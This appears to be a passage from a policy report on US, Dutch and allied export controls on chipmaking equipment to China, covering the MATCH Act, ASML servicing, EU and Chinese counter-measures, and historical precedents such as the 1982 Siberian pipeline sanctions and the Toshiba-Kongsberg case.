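Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that ties built on American chips, cloud services and models will last because countries that rely on them will find it costly to switch. That may be true of the Emirates, but the cost of switching gives the Dutch little reason to stop ASML's sales to China.

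### Durability and delay

The Dutch government argues that export controls work best through voluntary cooperation. Benson and Linafelter, writing for CSIS, argue similarly, pointing out that discreet steps let the Dutch and Japanese restrict their toolmakers while limiting Chinese retaliation. The best evidence for this view is the Dutch refusal to license EUV exports to China, which has outlasted two Dutch prime ministers and two changes of American president. But this was an easy case because the Dutch already controlled EUV machines under Wassenaar, only one company made them, and China had never received one.

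The delays allowed heavy stockpiling of DUV machines. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough of them for three years of expansion. At the recent pace of deliveries, China would receive about 55 more immersion machines during another 11 months of talks. That wait might be worthwhile for a deal that also ended servicing, because it would affect all the machines in China, whereas a deal on new sales alone would leave the extra 55 running.

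Quiet bargaining can be faster than this. In 2019 the Dutch simply let a licence lapse. Most of the delay in 2023 came from drafting a new rule, giving notice of it and honouring old licences. A hold-out could agree to pause licences for controlled machines while talks continue, and to apply new rules from the day it announces them.

Washington's reliability is a harder problem. In 2025 the United States announced a rule extending its controls to affiliates of listed companies. Benson and Linafelter write that related American pressure helped lead to the Dutch takeover of Nexperia and therefore to China's retaliation. Washington then suspended the rule for a year in a deal with Beijing. The deal restored trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and the newsletter amuse on X praises the suspension as flexible bargaining. But an ally may hesitate to accept losses for a control that Washington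 might later trade away.

### Signs that bargaining has failed

Even slow bargaining produces letters, drafts and dates. After the American controls of October 2022, the Dutch government sent parliament a letter within five months and published its order within nine. The Dutch have published no equivalent rule on servicing in the 32 months since the American request became public. That is almost three times the longest earlier delay, and it is the strongest sign of failure so far.

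The Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act is weaker evidence, because a government can reject an ultimatum and still tighten its own rules. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch objected to the bill's reach over ASML's sales.

New licences would be stronger evidence of a Dutch reversal. In April 2026 Representative John Moolenaar warned that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The Dutch would be reversing what they did in 2023 if they licensed a controlled model for a plant that makes advanced chips, or repealed a control without replacing it. A shipment to a car-chip plant would only use a known gap in the controls.

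The clearest test of whether to keep bargaining is whether the hold-out refuses an offer that covers most of its losses. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Washington could make such an offer. It could name the plants where servicing must stop, offer orders or money in return, and ask for a pause in licensing while officials settle the details. If the Dutch refused both the offer and the pause, more talks would mostly give Chinese fabs time to buy machines.

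## Applying one country's controls to another country's exports

If the Dutch refuse even a generous offer, the United States can try to regulate ASML's exports itself. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that supply chipmaking equipment a deadline to match American controls on China. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to exports from any country that missed the deadline.

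### Progress in Congress

The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Members of both parties introduced it in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that month by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. By July the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Support grew after reports that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese asset. The scandal led both parties to push for stricter chip controls, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

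Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Act to the final defence package, along with the Chip Security Act, but they have not published the package or put it to a vote. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier provisions would have banned the work outright.

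That change brings the Act closer to the House version, which requires a licence for servicing but does not direct officials to refuse it. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies will have eight months to comply. That fits both the House's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus its 90-day extension, so the deadline in the final text is still uncertain.

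### The House timetable

The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the steps below. The dates apply if the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

| Days after enactment | What American officials must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open talks with allied supplier countries | 20 December 2026 |
| 90 | Finish a review of which equipment and which Chinese factories to control | 20 March 2027 |
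| 120 | Report to Congress on the talks and on any further incentives that allies need | 19 April 2027 |
| 240 | Publish rules for American equipment, and either certify that all allies have matched them or list those that have not | 17 August 2027 |
| 300 | Certify or list, if Commerce has used its one waiver | 16 October 2027 |

The 90-day review must identify "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China cannot make in high volume and to the market leader's standard. It must also identify the factories to cut off. These include Chinese plants that make advanced chips and the plants of SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

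An ally would have to require licences, under a presumption of denial, for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China and for any covered item going to a listed factory. It would also have to require licences for servicing. The countrywide rule exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and run.

Chokepoint equipment includes components, and the review must consider optics and lasers, so the Act could affect countries that make no complete machines. Germany, where ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are based, might therefore have to change its own rules.

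Officials can certify compliance only for all supplier countries together. If any country falls short, they must name it to Congress, and Commerce must then restrict that country's chokepoint equipment and prohibit its exports to the listed factories. As written, the servicing rule would require an American licence to service any machine at those factories, whichever country it came from. If the Netherlands refused to comply, Tokyo Electron's engineers could need American licences even if Japan had complied, unless Commerce used a separate power to exempt Japan.

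The waiver lasts up to 60 days and needs the agreement of the secretaries of state, defence and energy. They must certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. They must also report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. The text does not impose this reporting duty for the first 240 days. At the recent pace of about 60 immersion machines a year, China would receive about 39 in 240 days and 49 in 300, even if its chipmakers did not rush to buy.

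The Dutch could meet the deadline if they wanted to. In 2023 they took about six months from announcing their lithography controls to bringing them into force.

### The zero-percent threshold

At the general de minimis threshold of 25 per cent, a $150 million EUV machine like the one ASML tried to sell to China in 2019 would fall under US export law only if it contained more than $37.5 million of controlled American content. Under the MATCH Act, any amount would be enough, so one controlled American part could bring the whole machine under US law. The Act also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which in practice means nearly every modern machine.

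The United States did this on a small scale in 2023, when it required U.S. export licenses for two models of ASML machine. Three Dutch parties urged the cabinet to defend ASML more strongly, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*, and one of them, the liberal D66, now runs the trade ministry.

The House text suggests removing existing exemptions for allies as one way to carry out the Act. Commerce could therefore carry out much of it by removing the Netherlands and Japan from the list of countries that BIS exempted from its equipment rule in December 2024.

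### What counts as matching

An ally can adopt controls and licensing policies that differ from the American ones if they have the "same practical effect", a phrase the House text does not define. Dutch law offers no obvious way to blacklist SMIC, for example, but the government could require licences for all immersion machines and refuse every application from an advanced SMIC plant. Chinese buyers would get the same result as under the American rules. If Dutch officials controlled the same machines but approved half the applications, they would fail the test.

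American officials would need to see individual licensing decisions to tell these cases apart. Those decisions would reveal ASML's sales, and publishing them could provoke Chinese retaliation. An amendment that Representative Michael Baumgartner submitted in June for the House defence bill would let officials give Congress their certifications in confidence. That would suit governments that insisted on secrecy in 2023.

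If a listed country later adopts matching controls, American officials may lift their own after showing Congress the evidence and explaining how they will monitor compliance. The offer is less attractive because officials do not have to lift the controls. If they find that the country has since weakened its controls, including through lenient licensing, they must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of the finding. This arrangement is a better incentive than the unconditional exemption of December 2024.

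The Act would also require the Commerce Department to put the same countrywide controls on American equipment, so a later president could not quietly let Applied Materials sell equipment that ASML may not. But the Act covers only equipment, so it does not address the Dutch complaint that Washington licensed H200 chips for China.

The House version expires after five years, though proceedings and obligations from before that date continue. The Senate bill has no expiry date. ChinaTalk's warning that the Act would carve controls on chipmaking equipment "into stone" is therefore fair for the Senate bill but too strong for the House version.

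### The Senate version

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, differs from the House text in several ways.

| | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing of listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |
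| Content threshold | Any controlled American content | Any American content |
| Chinese companies covered | Advanced-chip plants, certain listed companies and toolmakers | These, plus Huawei, Hua Hong and a wide range of affiliates and partners |
| What triggers American controls on an ally | The ally has not matched them | The same, and officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm national security |
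| Expiry | Five years | None |

The Senate bill is stricter in most respects but makes it easier for the administration to avoid a confrontation. A president who did not want to act against the Dutch could withhold the finding that delay would harm national security. Officials would then miss the certification deadline, but the administration would not have to impose controls. Under the House text, it must impose them whenever officials cannot certify that every ally has complied.

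The Senate bill also defines more precisely when China can supply itself. A tool no longer meets the chokepoint test once Chinese firms can meet 75 per cent of demand in countries of concern and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use the Chinese product. Both versions control immersion machines from the start as part of a minimum list, so Chinese progress would first affect the controls on tools that officials had added themselves.

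### Where American leverage comes from

ASML cannot easily avoid American law because its laser maker, Cymer, is an American company. The House text specifically allows Commerce to control foreign machines by restricting how manufacturers use essential American components. Commerce could let Cymer ship lasers to the Netherlands on condition that ASML does not put them in machines for listed Chinese factories.

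If Japan also refused to comply, ASML might eventually switch to lasers from Japan's Gigaphoton. It would still have to replace every other controlled American part, and even then its machines would contain American-designed chips.

Commerce would also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking the rules, which would make it hard for a company to claim ignorance. BIS recently enforced its rules on a European company's foreign-made goods, penalizing Bosch $36 million for its sales to Huawei.

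The strongest threat is to cut a company off from American parts. ASML earns about four-fifths of its revenue outside China, and it needs American parts for those sales too. Under that threat, it would almost certainly stop selling to China, whatever the Dutch government thought of the law.

### Where it ends

Washington would find that threat hard to carry out, because American chipmakers need ASML as much as it needs them. Amuse on X points out that Intel designed its next manufacturing process to use ASML's most advanced EUV machines, and that Elon Musk has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries. A complete cutoff would delay the American factories that the controls are meant to keep ahead. Fines and refused licences are more believable threats.

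American officials cannot cancel a Dutch licence, make Dutch customs stop a shipment or search ASML's offices in Veldhoven. Unless Dutch officials helped, they would have to rely largely on the company's own records. Those records may be enough for new lithography machines, which are large, few and easy to count. Servicing is harder to police, because an engineer can give advice remotely or carry a small part in a suitcase.

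Restricting service on machines already in China raises a further legal problem. The House text cites General Prohibition 10, an American rule against servicing goods when one knows of an export violation involving them. But many of ASML's machines reached China lawfully under the rules of the time, so Commerce would need another basis for claiming authority over the machines or parts, such as their American content.

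The United States has the least leverage over companies that have no American business to lose. The House text would also have Commerce send warning letters to Chinese toolmakers, but those companies have little reason to obey. Washington could also do little about an engineer in Shanghai who leaves ASML for a Chinese fab.

The hardest case is a company whose own government orders it not to comply. American courts have sometimes excused companies for breaking antitrust law when a foreign government compelled them to, but the export regulations contain no such general exemption. BIS could also restrict the company's access to American goods without going to court first. In practice, the outcome would depend on how much economic damage each government was willing to accept, as it did in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

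### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government mainly objects that export control is a national matter. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised the US bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, citing Reuters). In November he told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

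Sjoerdsma also said that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That probably overstates the effect of the House version, because ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories there and perhaps sell some older types of machine to factories not on the list. Most of its Chinese revenue would still be at risk.

Other ministers have also openly opposed the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December (Reuters, cited in Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*). A week earlier, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the government was focused on stopping the bill (Reuters, cited in Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

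Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to POLITICO reporting relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industry to protect, including Zeiss, which warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide.

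The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He told the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, that the EU shared the aim of preventing misuse of advanced technology, and said afterwards that Greer was willing to keep talking, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). Šefčovič also cited the absence of leakage as evidence that European controls work. But the American complaint is mainly about machines that ASML sells and services lawfully.

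Japan would have to change its rules at least as much as the Netherlands, since it has neither a presumption of denial nor a bar on servicing. Chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in his endorsement in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The Japanese government has another reason to worry about an American law that names its exports, since it wrote its own controls to avoid singling out China.

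### The sponsors' reply

Supporters argue that allies have had enough time. According to ChinaTalk, Washington typically tightens its rules first and gives the Dutch and Japanese a grace period to catch up, but Congress now considers that period over. Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead Senate sponsor, complains that stricter American rules put "American companies last" while allied firms fill the gap.

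Amuse on X, which opposes the Act, cites figures that its sponsors also use. An investigation led by Representative John Moolenaar found that five American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The figures show that China bought far more equipment after the controls began, but they are weaker evidence of backfilling by allies, because the total includes American companies' sales.

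The sponsors' emphasis on fair competition also helps the Dutch argue that the bill is partly about protecting American toolmakers, though a rule can do that and serve national security too. On security grounds, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that DUV machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers, and that ending it could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

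Opponents in Washington object more to Congress setting the terms of pressure on the Dutch than to the pressure itself. Amuse on X argues that a fixed test would prevent President Trump from accepting a better deal, such as an immediate end to servicing at the most important plants in return for continued sales to older ones. The Dutch would then have more reason to lobby Congress, seek support in Brussels and wait than to prepare an offer. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the Act to equipment for advanced chips. Three American industry groups, including the chip-equipment association SEMI, have warned that technical definitions in a statute will go out of date.

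The Dutch have done much of what this argument predicts. But they did not agree to stop servicing, even though American negotiators had full discretion for more than two years after asking them to. A deadline might produce a better offer than open-ended talks if the Dutch believe that Washington will act on it.

### Whether Washington would enforce the Act

The Dutch already have reason to doubt that. According to Amuse on X, their trade minister plans to ask the administration not to enforce the Act if it passes. President Trump set a precedent in 2025 when he told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

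ASML's legal obligations would depend on the form that non-enforcement took. The Act instructs Commerce to write rules for foreign equipment but does not itself forbid a Dutch company from selling anything. The House text sets no separate deadline for those rules once the 240 days have passed. If Commerce never issued them, ASML would have no new American rule to follow.

If Commerce issued the rules and then ignored violations, ASML would face much more risk, because American authorities generally have five years to bring a case and a future president could punish sales that this one had tolerated. ASML's lawyers would probably advise it to obey the rules anyway. The company would be safer if BIS granted it licences, which the softer servicing provision seems to allow.

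Congress could find it difficult to make the administration act. The House text keeps export controls exempt from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so an American toolmaker would struggle to sue Commerce for inaction. Congress is more likely to use hearings and budget conditions. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was an original sponsor of the bill.

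Licensing would also give the administration a bargaining tool. Officials could approve some servicing in return for Dutch controls on new machines, or approve it slowly, which can have much the same effect as a refusal when a fab is waiting for a replacement laser.

### European counter-measures

The EU's most direct legal defence is its Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. To cover the MATCH Act, the European Commission would have to add it to the annex, and the European Parliament and member governments could object.

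The statute has a poor record of changing what companies do. The EU updated it in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, but large European companies such as the oil firm Total left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. A company can ask the Commission for permission to obey the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage its interests. ASML would have an unusually good case for permission, so the Commission might approve the compliance that the statute was meant to prevent.

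Trade retaliation would put more pressure on Washington. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is preparing for the Act's passage. Sjoerdsma told reporters that his colleagues agreed that a common response was needed, but he would not say what it might be, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, which credits Reuters. A 2023 EU law on economic coercion allows tariffs and limits on market access if a qualified majority of member governments agrees that coercion has taken place.

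Šefčovič has also announced a new tool for restricting access to the EU's single market, according to 聯合新聞網's *關切美出口管制法案 歐盟促透過對等協商達共識*. He was speaking about economic security in general, so the tool may be aimed at China as much as at the United States.

Retaliation would be expensive for the EU. Its exports to the United States were worth €555 billion in 2025, about 60 times what ASML sells to China in a year. The two sides are already arguing over new American tariffs, which the EU is trying to keep within a 15 per cent ceiling agreed in 2025. Member states such as Portugal or Sweden may support the Dutch in a meeting but be unwilling to risk their own exports to protect ASML's.

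### Chinese counter-measures and Nexperia

IO+ reports that decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. These could apply to ASML's agreements to deliver or maintain machines. Its staff, spare parts and unpaid bills in China would be within reach of the Chinese authorities.

However, harsh enforcement would hurt China, because foreign companies would hesitate to sign long contracts or keep valuable equipment there. China also wants ASML's engineers to keep servicing equipment in the country, and driving the company out would end whatever servicing the American ban has not already stopped.

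Restrictions on raw materials would reach companies well beyond those that obey the Act. In October 2025 China announced rare-earth controls that would have applied to some foreign-made goods if Chinese material made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, the same logic as the American content threshold. China later suspended the controls in a deal with Washington. Reviving them would quickly hurt European and American manufacturers, but would also give those manufacturers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

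The Nexperia dispute of 2025 is the best recent test of how an ally copes with such pressure. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. BIS had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of key decisions at the company, saying it feared Europe would lose technology and production capacity.

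China responded within days by blocking exports from the Chinese plants where Nexperia packages most of its chips. Carmakers had few quick substitutes because they must test even simple parts before using them. Trade resumed after the United States suspended its ownership rule in November. The Dutch government then suspended its order, about seven weeks after issuing it.

The Dutch intervened in Nexperia partly for their own reasons. But the dispute showed them that China can stop European factories by withholding parts worth a few cents, and that Washington may drop the rule that started a dispute while an ally is still dealing with the consequences. An American promise to share the costs of retaliation would address these concerns better than another deadline. The House text requires officials to assess what incentives allies need, but does not fund those incentives.

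### A company caught between two laws

Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain ten immersion machines at a listed Chinese factory until 2029. The American controls take effect in August 2027, and BIS refuses ASML a servicing licence. The table shows ASML's main choices, assuming the EU has added the Act to its Blocking Statute.

| ASML's choice | American law | Chinese decrees | EU Blocking Statute |
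|---|---|---|---|
| Keep servicing the machines | Violation, with fines and possible loss of American parts | No conflict | No conflict |
| Stop because BIS refused a licence | No conflict | Possible penalties for breaking the contract | Violation, unless the Commission gives permission |
| Stop because the Dutch government refused a licence | No conflict | Possible penalties, depending on how China treats Dutch rules | No conflict, because ASML is obeying Dutch law |
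| Finish the contract but not renew it | Violation until 2029 | Probably no broken contract | Depends on why ASML did not renew |

ASML would probably stop servicing the machines, because losing American parts could halt production for every customer. China could weaken that incentive by cutting off materials that ASML or its suppliers need for all their machines. ASML's whole business would then be under threat from both countries, and it could not remove both threats by itself.

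A Dutch refusal to grant a licence would leave ASML with the fewest legal conflicts, because it would satisfy Washington without breaking European law. The Dutch government could also present the measure as a general security rule, as it did in 2023, which might make retaliation less likely. ASML could prepare by writing shorter service contracts that let it stop service if any government refuses a licence. Chinese customers may resist such terms, and Chinese courts may not honour them, but without them ASML would have a weaker defence in a dispute.

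## Whether a control regime survives a member's non-compliance

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States each restrict exports by their chip toolmakers partly because the others do. If one of them keeps selling, the others give up the same sales for less security, and they may lift their own restrictions. A regime remains effective if the target country still gets fewer of the controlled goods, or gets them later. Several past regimes were much better at surviving in name, by continuing to meet and publish lists, than at limiting or delaying supply.

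### How one defection can spread

Suppose restraint costs a member 10 in lost sales. If every supplier complies, that restraint buys security worth 15 to the member, which therefore gains 5 by staying in. Now suppose a hold-out restores 42 per cent of the withheld supply, as in the earlier backfilling example. The member's restraint buys only the remaining 58 per cent of the security:

15 × 0.58 = 8.7

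The member still loses sales worth 10, so restraint makes it 1.3 worse off. It will leave unless the penalties for leaving or the side benefits of staying exceed 1.3.

The member breaks even when the hold-out restores a third of the supply, because 15 × 2/3 = 10. The complying countries therefore don't have to stop the hold-out's sales completely. If they persuaded the hold-out to cut the restored share from 42 to 30 per cent, the member would stay.

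One departure can cause another when members' costs differ. Suppose three members all value full compliance at 15, but restraint costs them 13, 10 and 8. A hold-out that restores 20 per cent of supply lowers the value to 12, and the member with the highest cost leaves. If its sales raise the restored share to 42 per cent, the value falls to 8.7 and the second member leaves. The third stays only while the restored share is below about 47 per cent. A side payment of slightly more than 1 to the first member would have prevented both departures.

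These numbers depend on the assumption that the countries sell substitutes. ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etching tools do different jobs in the same fab, so a Japanese refusal to sell etching tools could still delay a Chinese fab that had plenty of Dutch machines. Dutch sales weaken Japan's reasons for restraint most in lithography, where Nikon competes with ASML, and less in etching, at least until Chinese toolmakers can supply the etching tools Japan withholds.

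The example also assumes that the member's own sales would cancel the whole benefit. A small supplier could sell and still keep most of the security that the others' restraint provides, so it has a reason to leave even when nobody else has left. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for treaties on shared resources, which, like export controls, no outside authority can enforce. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving. Such agreements achieve little when many countries are involved, both in Barrett's model of countries deciding whether to sign and in his model of countries dealing with each other repeatedly.

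That is mildly encouraging for controls on chipmaking equipment, which has few suppliers. But in the repeated model, a threatened punishment deters non-compliance only if the other members would still want to carry it out when the time came. A threat to cut ASML off from American parts is not very credible, since Intel and other American chipmakers need ASML's machines.

Barrett's later article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The equivalent for chips would be separate agreements on EUV machines, DUV machines and servicing, so that a dispute over one does not endanger the rest. The Dutch position already looks like this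 in practice, since the Netherlands has refused to license EUV exports throughout the argument over servicing.

States sometimes join sanctions that cost them money. Using game theory, statistics and case studies, Martin (1992) found in *Coercive Cooperation* that multilateral sanctions often begin with one state pressing the others through persuasion, threats and promises, and that credible commitments win cooperation. A leading state can make its commitment credible by accepting losses itself, as the Biden administration did by restricting American toolmakers first in October 2022.

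### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. The ban affected a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts for all 41 of its compressor stations, but the stations' turbines needed rotors from General Electric.

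A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under an American licence. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences. The extended ban also covered contracts those firms had already signed.

European companies at first moved to comply, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), a history that draws heavily on Martin's book. But at the end of July, Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one powerful nation to stop existing contracts. Britain and France ordered their firms to deliver, and France threatened to requisition the factory of Dresser-France, an American-owned company. West Germany said that it could not stop its firm from delivering. Martin called this "negative bandwagoning". Each government's defiance made it safer for the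 next to defy the ban, and nobody recalculated the ban's security value after each defection, as happens in the numerical example above.

*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) told Congress that by October 1982 firms from Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had broken the American ban on supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Washington then barred those firms from buying American oil and gas equipment and technology. These penalties also hurt American exporters, and some members of Congress tried to overturn the ban.

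The allies had several reasons for resentment. Reagan had refused to restore an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, so American farmers kept their Soviet customers while European manufacturers were to lose theirs. In 1981 he had also asked Japan to stop Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. According to Nephew, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival Caterpillar to make the same export ten days after the Japanese prime minister agreed.

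The ban was also unlikely to stop the pipeline. In August 1982, the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* estimated that full deliveries would come about a year late. Soviet planners could start deliveries on time by using spare capacity in older pipelines, or they could take turbines from domestic projects at a high cost to their own economy. They may have used the older pipelines. Time's *Incident at Urengoi* reported that when gas deliveries to France began, only one or two of the 41 compressor stations existed, and Western specialists thought the gas was coming through the older network.

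Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982 and announced an agreement with the allies. According to the transcript of his address (Reagan Library, 1982), they agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas during a study of alternatives, strengthen controls on strategic goods, and coordinate export credits more closely. The British and French foreign ministers said that Washington had lifted the sanctions on its own, not as part of a deal.

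Minutes of a meeting four days earlier (National Security Council, 1982) give a more candid account. Secretary of State George Shultz said the allies had avoided discussing the sanctions, which let them feel they were not negotiating under duress, but their final approval depended on what Washington did about the sanctions. He expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline and did not want the ban still in place when they did, because that would look like failure. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them.

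Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, the allied text was basically an agreement to consider an agreement. He wanted to suspend the June measures and cancel them only once the allies made firm commitments, but Reagan cancelled them outright. Reagan then wrote to Thatcher that he had done so with the "clear expectation" of joint policies within months (Reagan (1982), in *Reagan letter to Thatcher*). European firms signed $1.5 billion worth of contracts with the Soviets in the next six months, according to Nephew, while some European buyers became wary of American suppliers.

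The pipeline ban therefore failed, but the main Western control regime, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), survived. Through COCOM, the United States, Japan and 14 NATO allies agreed which exports to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) describes a revival of COCOM in these years. COCOM added machine tools, robotics and chipmaking equipment to its list, admitted Spain, and settled a ten-year argument over computers.

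The sanctions contributed little to COCOM's revival, which began with a ministerial meeting in January 1982, five months before Reagan extended the ban. Shultz told the council that the improvements were already in progress. The National Academies panel attributed COCOM's resilience to a consensus that Western technology could strengthen the Soviet military. The allies had never agreed that buying Soviet gas was a comparable danger. Friction continued nonetheless, and William Root, a former State Department official, complained that Washington weakened discipline among the other members by habitually opening with unrealistic demands (*Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*).

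### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

COCOM's rules were stricter than Wassenaar's. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed every other member's consent. This prevented governments from quietly licensing large sales, but a company could still lie to its government.

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union eight large computer-controlled milling machines for about $28 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied controllers and software. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. COCOM prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba told the Japanese trade ministry that the first four machines, which had nine axes, were a two-axis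 model, and disguised the rest as drilling machines. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon or an informant at a Japanese trading company uncovered the sales.

The companies' own governments imposed the main penalties. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Both governments tightened their laws, and Japan doubled its number of export investigators. A Tokyo court, which could do much less under the old law, fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports.

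The fine alone would not have deterred Toshiba Machine. If the company had known of the export ban in advance and put its chance of punishment at 25 per cent, it would have expected to lose about $25 million in other sales, slightly less than the two contracts were worth.

The Senate voted 92 to 5 to punish Toshiba by banning imports of its products, but American companies that depended on those products lobbied against the ban (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*). The Reagan administration also opposed it, arguing that the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987). The US government later stopped buying Toshiba computers and certain other products until the end of 1991.

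Leaving enforcement to allied governments had limits. Norwegian police found that over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba's eight machines were a small part of the trade. Of the governments concerned, only West Germany had answered Norway's requests for help, and officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed documents about the sales.

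COCOM survived this in name until 1994, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed. Whether it remained effective is harder to judge. A National Academies panel called it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", but that assessment came before the Norwegian findings. The secrecy of the sales may have protected the regime, because governments that don't know about a breach have no reason to copy it, but navies still had to track the quieter submarines.

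### China's reactors for Pakistan

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. Since 1992 its guidelines have barred members from supplying reactors to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless international inspectors have access to all of that country's nuclear facilities. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, does not allow this.

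When China joined the group in 2004, it had already contracted to build two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. According to people present, it told the other members that it would sell Pakistan no more power reactors, and it listed the goods it still owed under the old agreement (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). The Bush administration supported China's entry despite concern in Congress about Pakistan. By 2010 China was preparing to supply a third and fourth reactor.

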